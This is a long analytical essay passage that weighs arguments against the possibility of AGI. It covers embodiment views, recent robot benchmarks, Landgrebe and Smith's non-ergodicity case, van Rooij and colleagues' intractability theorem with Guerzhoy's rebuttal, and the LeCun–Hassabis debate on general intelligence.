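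Philosophers still disagree about these exchanges, but whether anyone can build AGI does not depend on who is right. In step 3, Searle assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so he would not have to change any of his premises if a computer could do every task that people do. He also held that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think if it had the causal powers of a brain.

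Some recent accounts of language models are likewise compatible with success. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's view that the models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. A machine with enough instrumental knowledge could still do a translator's job.

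### What robots could do in 2026

Dreyfus and Fjelland did make claims about performance, and robots are a more direct test of their claims about bodies than written benchmarks are. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into a robot's movements. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and failures are independent, the robot would handle 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time.

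Success rates on other tasks vary widely. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then controlled the robot in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

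The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a physical two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. The model's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but progress is speeding up. On five benchmarks that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

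These results count against the claim that a machine must grow up in a body before it can cope with ordinary objects, because none of these systems had anything like a childhood. The systems are still well short of human ability, since they fail half the time with a dustpan and few adults do. A simulator only approximates friction and soft materials, and nothing valuable breaks when an episode fails. The tests do not require a robot to work for weeks among people who interrupt it and change their minds, and in all of them the testers had already decided what the robot should do.

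### What defenders of embodiment can still argue

*The Metaphysics We Train* accepts that neural networks escape Dreyfus's objection to rules, but criticizes how they handle context. Most language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, which represents words as lists of numbers. To calculate how much one word should affect the interpretation of another, it multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The paper objects that the machine calculates relevance without caring about anything, whereas people have bodies and lives to look after, so things matter to them.

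By itself, the distinction between calculating and caring is a claim about inner life, like Searle's. It becomes a claim about performance if we add Dreyfus's point that needs often start out vague. Someone who runs a household has to notice that something is wrong before anyone has described it, and then work out how to fix it. A machine with no needs of its own might be excellent at tasks that people specify but poor at finding tasks worth doing. This is the best current defence of embodiment, because it predicts failure in the situations that the robot tests leave out. But it is still only a prediction, and the distinction does not rule out a machine that learns what people want from their reactions without wanting anything itself.

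In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with the embodiment view that intelligence needs grounding, a connection between symbols and what they stand for, but argue that a body is sufficient but not necessary for it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also criticizes language models for lacking grounding. He proposes replacing them with systems that build models of the world and learn through embodiment (*Asymmetric Communication*, 2026), so his criticism applies to present methods and not to AGI as such.

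Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human beings are the only example of general intelligence available for study, which makes it hard to tell whether a body is necessary. All humans have bodies and childhoods, but they also all have livers, so a trait they share need not be a requirement for intelligence. Supposing that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 makes the strong version of the embodiment view easier to assess. If general intelligence required 18 years of growing up at human speed, the machine would have had to start in about 2010, and nobody was raising one then. Someone who holds that view should therefore rule out AGI by the end of 2028, unless simulation can compress a childhood into a few months, but the view gives no reason to rule it out by 2050.

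## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith rule out AGI by 2050 or any later date. They agree with Dreyfus that programs made of logical rules were bound to fail, but base their own case on the mathematics of complex systems. In their view, a person is a kind of physical system that mathematics cannot capture, and a computer can only run mathematical models. They do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

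### From conversation to the whole nervous system

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, start from conversation and reason in four steps.

1. There can be no mathematical model of the way people behave in dialogue.
2. A computer program has to implement a mathematical model, so no program can behave that way.
3. A machine that cannot converse as people do is not an AGI.
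4. So there can be no AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith support step 1 with an imaginary conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that makes Jack think back to the third round, which reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. When he mentions it, Mary can't see the connection, though Jack can. Landgrebe and Smith call such replies "erratic" and conclude that no formula can connect them with what came before. They add that people talk about so many things that no collection of dialogues could be large enough to train a machine, and that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid.

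Many traditional models of processes over time assume that the next step depends only on the present one. Conversation breaks that assumption, but so does a language model, which can use the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length, to choose each word. In 2019 the best evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view was the poor quality of the machines. GPT-2, an early language model, had answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. Six years later, GPT-4.5 passed for a person in typed conversation. This shows that erratic replies were less of an obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith thought, although it does not meet their standard, which requires a machine to speak aloud, see the other person, do more than react, and keep going for any length of time.

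In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published three years after the paper, Landgrebe and Smith extended the argument from dialogue to the whole nervous system.

1. An AGI must be at least as intelligent as human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, one needs a mathematical model that predicts it.
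4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Simon (2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time, different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, small initial differences can become large, and the system is non-ergodic. Examples include the weather, the stock market and animals. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that engineers will never build a machine that matches the general cognitive performance of even a crow. Their second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps the same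 core argument and also applies it to language models.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

In an essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make non-ergodicity the centre of the case. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible examples at once. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means:

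lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X along a single history as the length of that history, T, grows without limit. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probability. For example, a molecule in a bottle of still water eventually spends equal time in equal parts of the bottle, and at any moment the molecules are also spread evenly through the bottle. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ or if the average along a single history never settles down.

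Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

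If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. Only the roughly 14% of players who win at least 56 rounds finish ahead. A few extremely lucky players have nearly all the money, so we can predict almost nothing about any particular player from the average.

### From the bet to machine learning

A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on training examples. This average predicts its future errors well only if future cases come from the same distribution (the same pattern of probabilities) as the training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have sorted, and may fail when spammers change their methods.

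Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine in the human world is always like the outdated spam filter. They infer that, because human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, the situations a machine meets will never match its training data. However small its errors in training, it may therefore still do badly afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes their book as describing the examples as coming from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution".

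But a process can be non-ergodic without changing in this way, and Peters's gamble is an example. The two factors and their probabilities are the same in every round, so anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could learn them and would then know all that can be known about the next one. The difference between the averages also disappears if we track the logarithm of wealth, which changes by about −0.053 a round on average, both across all players and, in the long run, for each player. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which may have no such regularity. But in that case the systems are hard to model because they lack regularity, and showing that a system is non-ergodic is not enough to show that it lacks regularity.

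A simpler example is a bag of coins in which half land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time. Someone draws one coin and keeps tossing it. The average over all the coins is 50% heads, but no single coin's long-run average approaches that, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner who knows about the bag can still quickly tell which kind of coin was drawn. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

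*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with transformer networks. The researchers trained them on sequences from many biased coins and then tested them on one coin at a time. The networks inferred each coin's bias from the earlier tosses, and their predictions improved as the sequence got longer. The experiment shows that machines can learn from a non-ergodic source, but not that they can cope with a source unlike any in their training, which is the harder problem Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

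Even when the distribution does change, the conclusion is too strong, because a machine can succeed without a guarantee that it will. A doctor who moves to another country meets different patients and diseases. No theorem guarantees that the doctor's training will carry over, but much of it does because human bodies are similar everywhere. To prove that machines must fail, one would have to show that old and new situations have nothing in common that a machine could use.

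### What a neural network can represent

Defenders of neural networks sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It applies to a simple network that takes a list of numbers x and calculates

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Each unit in the network's single hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs (with weights A), adds a constant (b), and applies a fixed function (σ). The network then takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs (with weights C). Training adjusts A, b and C.

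The theorem guarantees that, if σ is not a polynomial, networks of this form can approximate any continuous function f (one whose output never jumps) on any closed and bounded region of inputs. For any tolerance above zero, however small, some network stays within that tolerance of f everywhere in the region.

The reason is easy to see with only one input. Let σ be an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A large weight makes the curve so steep that it is almost a step. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow block, and enough blocks of the right heights will closely follow any continuous curve. Polynomials do not work because adding more units does not raise the degree. A sum of cubic curves, for example, always has degree three or less.

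So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out three restrictions:

- It states that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them.
- It covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the range of situations in nature is open and shifting.
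- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for a non-ergodic system.

The first restriction is correct and important, because a network is useful only if someone can find it. The other two are weaker than they seem. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, each with a limited brightness range, so its images fall within a bounded region even if the world in front of it keeps changing. And a function that seems unstable may only be missing an input. The right answer to "Is the shop open?" changes from hour to hour, but the function is stable if its inputs include the time and the shop's opening hours. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that in real life the list of relevant inputs never ends. But people manage with a short list, and the machine only has to do as well as they do.

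The pair also concede that the capacity to represent behaviour "is not the bottleneck", so the dispute is about whether anyone can find the right network.

### Whether the obstacle is mathematical

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They distinguish between what present technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid and what mathematics forbids, and they say they mostly mean that mathematics forbids AGI. One of their examples of mathematical impossibility is a program that solves the halting problem.

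The computer scientist Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith give no proof like Turing's, which assumes that the program exists and derives a contradiction. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program copes with the world as well as a person. Rapaport distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from the "Logical Cannot", the claim that no other mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first.

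Landgrebe and Smith try to close the gap by arguing that a solution would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. He notes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. That definition makes premise 4 true but trivial. They would then have to show that the nervous system fits the definition, which their opponents deny.

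They also say it is mathematically impossible to write an exact general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract each other by gravity. But engineers do not need one. Simon points out that NASA's recent missions to asteroids succeeded with good approximations.

By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith had moved closer to Rapaport's position than their talk of mathematical impossibility suggests. They claim that nobody can obtain the relevant equations and starting conditions for a complex system, which they call "in-practice unobtainability", and this is also their main objection to simulating a brain. They say they do not claim that such a system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. Their claim is therefore about what scientists and engineers can find out, and while it might be true, it is much less secure than a theorem.

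### Whether AGI needs a model of a human being

Premise 2 is the weakest in the argument. Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as a machine that either equals human intelligence or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. A machine could do the second without working like a person. Rapaport compares their reasoning to arguing that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

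Rapaport also distinguishes simulating from emulating. A program simulates a person's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates the person if it also goes through the same internal steps. Two pupils can get the same right answer to a division problem, one by the usual pencil-and-paper method and the other by repeated subtraction. On his account, most AI researchers want only the right results.

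AGI does not require simulating a particular person. Simon points out that a model may produce realistic hurricanes even if it cannot predict where a particular hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a machine might be generally intelligent even if nobody could use it to predict what you or I will say next. In the conversation between Mary and Jack, a machine in Jack's place would only have to say something sensible of its own, without guessing his private memory.

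This also creates a difficulty for premise 3, because "model" can mean two things. If a model is something that predicts how a human being will behave, an AGI does not need one. If every program counts as a model, as Landgrebe and Smith sometimes suggest, an AGI does need one. But premise 4 then amounts to the claim that no program can do what a complex system does, which makes the argument circular.

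Rapaport's other main objection is that the models do not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that they ask only for "adequate" models, which Simon explains as models accurate enough for the task at hand, but they set the standard for adequacy very high. In a passage on self-driving cars that Rapaport quotes, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. The cars would be adequate if they had fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of the accidents were of a new kind.

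Imperfect models may even be an advantage. A balloonist can fly by knowing that hot air rises, but would never take off if they tried to track every atom of gas. Rapaport argues that all thinking, in people as well as machines, relies on imperfect models, because anyone who took in every detail of the world would be unable to act.

### Whether brains escape the objection

People also learn from a finite past and must deal with a future that differs from it. If this were enough to prevent intelligent behaviour, human beings would not be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability.

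It is hard to believe that any adult meets a new situation unprepared. Someone in a new kind of emergency has decades of experience with people and objects, and a nervous system that evolution has shaped over millions of years. Landgrebe and Smith emphasised this preparation in 2019, writing that a person in conversation draws on an entire personal history and on abilities that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive. If this preparation explains how people cope, then a finite past can prepare a system for new situations, and anyone who claims that a machine's past cannot do so needs a separate argument.

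Simon argues that if people do not really cope with hurricanes, an AGI does not have to either, and that if they do cope, they do it with flawed forecasts, many of which come from computers. Either way, an AGI would not need the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible.

They might answer that a brain is a complex system and a computer is not, so only the brain can produce the right behaviour. Simon doubts this too. The usual way to train a neural network is to adjust its weights in small steps that reduce the error. This can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves. Where it ends up depends on where it began, so training is itself non-ergodic. An ordinary computer can therefore run a process with at least one of the features that are supposed to make brains impossible to model, though this does not make the network intelligent.

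In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith thought that people can deal with erratic conversation because they have intentions, which machines lack. But they allowed that any entity with real intentions and the ability to modify itself could evolve to converse, even without neurons or DNA. The question is then whether a program could have intentions, or something that does the same job, and non-ergodicity does not settle that.

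### The prediction about unfamiliar sequences

In their essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on tests that use non-ergodic data, withhold it from training, renew it continually and resist attempts to tune for it. They say this is because machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) absent from their training material.

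The claim that models cannot cope with unfamiliar sequences is already false if taken literally. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Most of these strings are nonsense, but most sensible paragraphs are new too, so a language model that answers a letter written this morning is coping with an unfamiliar sequence. The disproof of Erdős's geometry conjecture also could not have been in a model's training text before anyone had found it.

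The prediction is more interesting if it is about situations that are new in kind, such as a job whose rules change halfway through. But Landgrebe and Smith would have to say in advance what counts as new in kind. Otherwise they could dismiss every success by saying the machine must have seen something similar before, and attribute every failure to the task being new.

In a fair test, outsiders would write the tasks after the machine's training has ended, keep them secret and use each one only once. Some tasks should last for weeks and include unannounced changes, such as new customers, different prices or a colleague who stops cooperating. The machine should be free to take notes and learn as it goes, because people do. A group of people with no special preparation should attempt the same tasks, since a task that they also fail reveals no difference between brains and machines. Both sides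 should agree beforehand on the score that would settle the matter.

If machines repeatedly equalled those people in such tests, the prediction would be wrong, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up premise 2 or premise 4. Repeated failure would be good evidence against the methods used to build the machines. It would not establish that AGI is impossible, because that claim covers every machine anyone will ever build, and a test can only include the ones that exist.

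## Two arguments from the theory of learning

A theorem about learning could apply to all the machines that nobody has built yet, which no test can include. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they regard as a proof that machine learning cannot feasibly produce AGI with present or future methods. Other critics use an older theorem to argue that no intelligence is general, not even human intelligence.

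### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, which a computer could in principle carry out. But they deny that anyone could find the right program in a realistic amount of time by training it on human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains a program to behave like a person, using examples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. They make Ingenia's job easier than any real one. The data contain no errors or bias, Ingenia has access to any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program exists. The program only has to be slightly better than chance at behaving like a person, and the training only has to work some of the time. They reason that if the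 job is intractable even under these conditions, it must be intractable in real life.

The formal version of the job is a problem they call AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of up to n bits, and D is the distribution that the examples come from. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that for situations drawn from D

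Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left side must exceed that fraction. The margin must be "non-negligible", meaning that it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d as n grows. Training must produce such a program with a probability δ(n) that is also non-negligible.

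Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are humanlike in each situation. A random choice is then right 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that is right 1.01% of the time is good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues' "Ingenia theorem" is that finding a program even this good is intractable.

### The proof

The proof supposes that Ingenia succeeds and derives something that computer scientists think is impossible, namely a fast solution to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a computer can draw as many examples as it likes, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. There is a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

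- Perfect: some efficient program of size k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
- Chance: no program of size k or less predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The computer has to find out which case is true. If c is ½ and n is 10,000, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by less than 1 in 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues use a result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) to show that the two cases are not easy to tell apart, even though they are so different.

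1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give its examples to M, with each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

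If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a non-negligible probability of producing a program that beats guessing. Even if that probability is only 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no permitted program beats guessing, M cannot produce one. Running M repeatedly would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast solution exists, M cannot exist either.

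### What the word "intractable" assumes

Whether Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable depends on an unsolved question. A standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Finding such values may be hard, but a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers can be checked quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

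Hirahara proved NP-hardness, but nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable. They are if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. Hirahara's proof and the procedure above also use random choices, so the Ingenia theorem needs a stronger assumption, that even methods that use random choices and occasionally make errors cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The theorem's proof therefore ends in a conclusion that experts believe is false but haven't disproved, rather than in a contradiction, as Turing's proof about halting does.

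NP-hardness also does not establish how quickly the time needed to solve a problem grows. Computer scientists used to argue that the growth is exponential by relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, as √n does. When n is 100, 2^n is about 10^30 and 2^√n is 1,024, although the new methods need not be nearly that fast.

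The refutation does not affect the Ingenia theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues state it in terms of polynomial time and NP-hardness, and P versus NP remains open. But they also write that any attempt to reach situations of human complexity will consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone supports only the claim that the resources needed eventually outgrow every polynomial. It does not establish the problem size at which they become impractical, and nobody can now strengthen the claim by assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

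The limit on program size also matters. In the "chance" case, no program of size k or less can predict y, but a larger one might. If M could return a much larger program, its success would no longer show which case was true. Engineers do not need the smallest adequate program and often use very large ones. Hirahara places the result between "proper" learning, where the learner must give its answer in a prescribed form, and "improper" learning, where any efficient program will do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the connection between learning in general and NP-hardness as still "elusive" despite sustained efforts.

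### Guerzhoy's reply

The main fault in the proof is that D stands for two different things, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's job, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, and M has to learn from the examples that the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies from it. A method that learns human behaviour very well might learn nothing from those examples, and then the procedure would give wrong answers.

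The proof would work if M instead had to handle every such distribution. But the problem would then be to learn any efficiently computable pattern from examples, which is not specific to people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such patterns are too hard to learn.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be wrong by applying it to other tasks. If we replace human behaviour with the photographs and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show, every step of the proof stays the same. The proof would then imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also make a simpler task unlearnable, that of sorting images by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, although a program only has to average the pixels and find the dividing line.

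The argument is mistaken because a problem can be hard in its worst cases without being hard in every case. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem had two variables instead of three, a computer could solve it quickly, because problems of that kind have a special structure. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) even argues that AI and other advances already bring most of the practical benefits that a proof of P = NP would promise. To prove that AGI by learning is intractable, one would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

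Ingenia's ideal conditions do not help with this. Van Rooij and colleagues say the conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real job. But their version of the job, though easier in some ways, may be much harder in another, because it requires learning an arbitrary distribution rather than the human one.

If an engineer trained a humanlike machine in 2028, and the proof applied to human behaviour, the training method would also give us a fast way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. It is hard to see why learning to hold a conversation should do that. If Guerzhoy is right, the method would not give us this, and the machine's existence would not be evidence about NP.

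### Attempts to rescue the theorem

A defender could look for hard cases in human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones that scramble their input, and a learner who saw only the inputs and outputs could not work out the algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such things, and complete data would include what they write down. The algorithm may also be in the training data as published code. If the output depends on a secret key missing from the data, the machine will fail, but so would a person given the same data.

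Van Rooij had already stressed online that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This comes closest to answering Guerzhoy, but the requirement excludes little, because computers can quickly generate ungrammatical nonsense that no person would produce.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In the same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without addressing the objection, and wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The 2024 paper had made a more cautious claim about dates, that humanlike AI was astronomically unlikely within "the next few decades or so". In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that training can never bring AI systems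 to human-level cognition.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems miss even the theorem's low standard, which is to do a little better than chance. This is hard to believe, because a language model picks each word or piece of a word from tens of thousands of candidates and matches the human writer's choice far more often than a random pick would. They reply that the likeness between models and people disappears under rigorous testing, and that success in simple situations will not carry over to complex ones. Rigorous tests do find differences, but a machine can differ from people in many ways and still meet the theorem's standard.

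AGI does not have to imitate people. A chess program can win with a move no human would consider, even though that move would count as a failure in AI-by-Learning. An engineer who trains a program by letting it play against itself, or by rewarding it for proofs that a computer can check, is not trying to solve Ingenia's problem.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also questions the assumption that P and NP differ. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy thinks people who believe the mind is physical should doubt the assumption before they believe in such luck. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that every way of making a mind is intractable. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution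 did not have to copy the behaviour of an existing species from examples.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Guerzhoy's main objection depends on the fact that a learning method can suit one distribution and not another. David Wolpert proved a precise version of this in the 1990s, called the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible patterns, with each counted equally, every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data.

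Suppose, for example, that every day is either wet or dry. A learner has seen that Monday is wet and must predict Tuesday and Wednesday. One method always predicts more of the same, and another always predicts the opposite. There are four ways the two days can turn out:

| Tuesday and Wednesday | "Same again": correct predictions | "Opposite": correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| wet, wet | 2 | 0 |
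| wet, dry | 1 | 1 |
| dry, wet | 1 | 1 |
| dry, dry | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of guessing also gets one day right on average. Watching the weather for a year first would not help, because every continuation would still count equally.

But real weather tends to persist. If each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, the four rows have probabilities of 64%, 16%, 4% and 16%. "Same again" then gets 1.48 days right on average and "opposite" gets 0.52, so "same again" has a better inductive bias for this climate. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency, before it sees the data, to favour some patterns over others, and no learner can generalise without one. The network that learned ImageNet had a helpful bias because it checked every part of a picture for the same small features, so once it could recognise an ear in one corner, it could recognise one in another.

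### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that humans are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

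Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He added that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a Turing machine can, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at almost all such problems. He supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task assigns "yes" or "no" to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. Describing every connection in a brain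 might take about 3 × 10^15 bits, so brains could perform at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of the tasks, which is practically none of them.

The calculation is correct, but nearly all the tasks it counts are useless. Most have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list its answers, which would take about 10^301,030 entries. Recognising a face is one of the rare tasks with a structure that a brain or a machine can use.

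Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines does not settle much either. An old laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. People differ from laptops in that they can learn an enormous variety of useful tasks from modest experience. Hassabis's examples of chess and airliners are better evidence of generality than his theoretical point, because they show how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that shaped it.

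LeCun's point about efficiency matters in practice, because with a fixed amount of memory and computing time, a machine built only for chess may well play chess better than one that must also cook and translate. Companies may therefore prefer specialised machines, but that does not make a general one impossible.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar goes further than LeCun and argues that the statement "this machine is an AGI" has no definite meaning until we specify a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A machine may count as an AGI under one choice and fail under another. The proof uses a machine that does well at one task and badly at another. It looks competent if the distribution contains only the first task and incompetent if it contains only the second.

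This is true, but it applies equally to people. A surgeon who knows no Finnish is highly competent if the tasks are operations and useless if they are Finnish crosswords. Speed also depends on what we measure it against, but the police can still fine a driver for doing 90 miles an hour.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can destroy generality. To prove this, Majumdar adds to the distribution a few tasks that the machine fails, until its failure rate exceeds the permitted one. But the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate, so the change cannot be arbitrarily small. If a machine fails 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, moving up to 4% of the probability onto its worst tasks leaves it within the limit.

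Majumdar also shows that no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program is an AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result about halting and applies to almost any question about how programs behave. For example, no program can decide in every case whether another program adds correctly, but we can still build pocket calculators and have good reasons to trust them. Similarly, Majumdar's result does not rule out building an AGI or testing a particular machine thoroughly.

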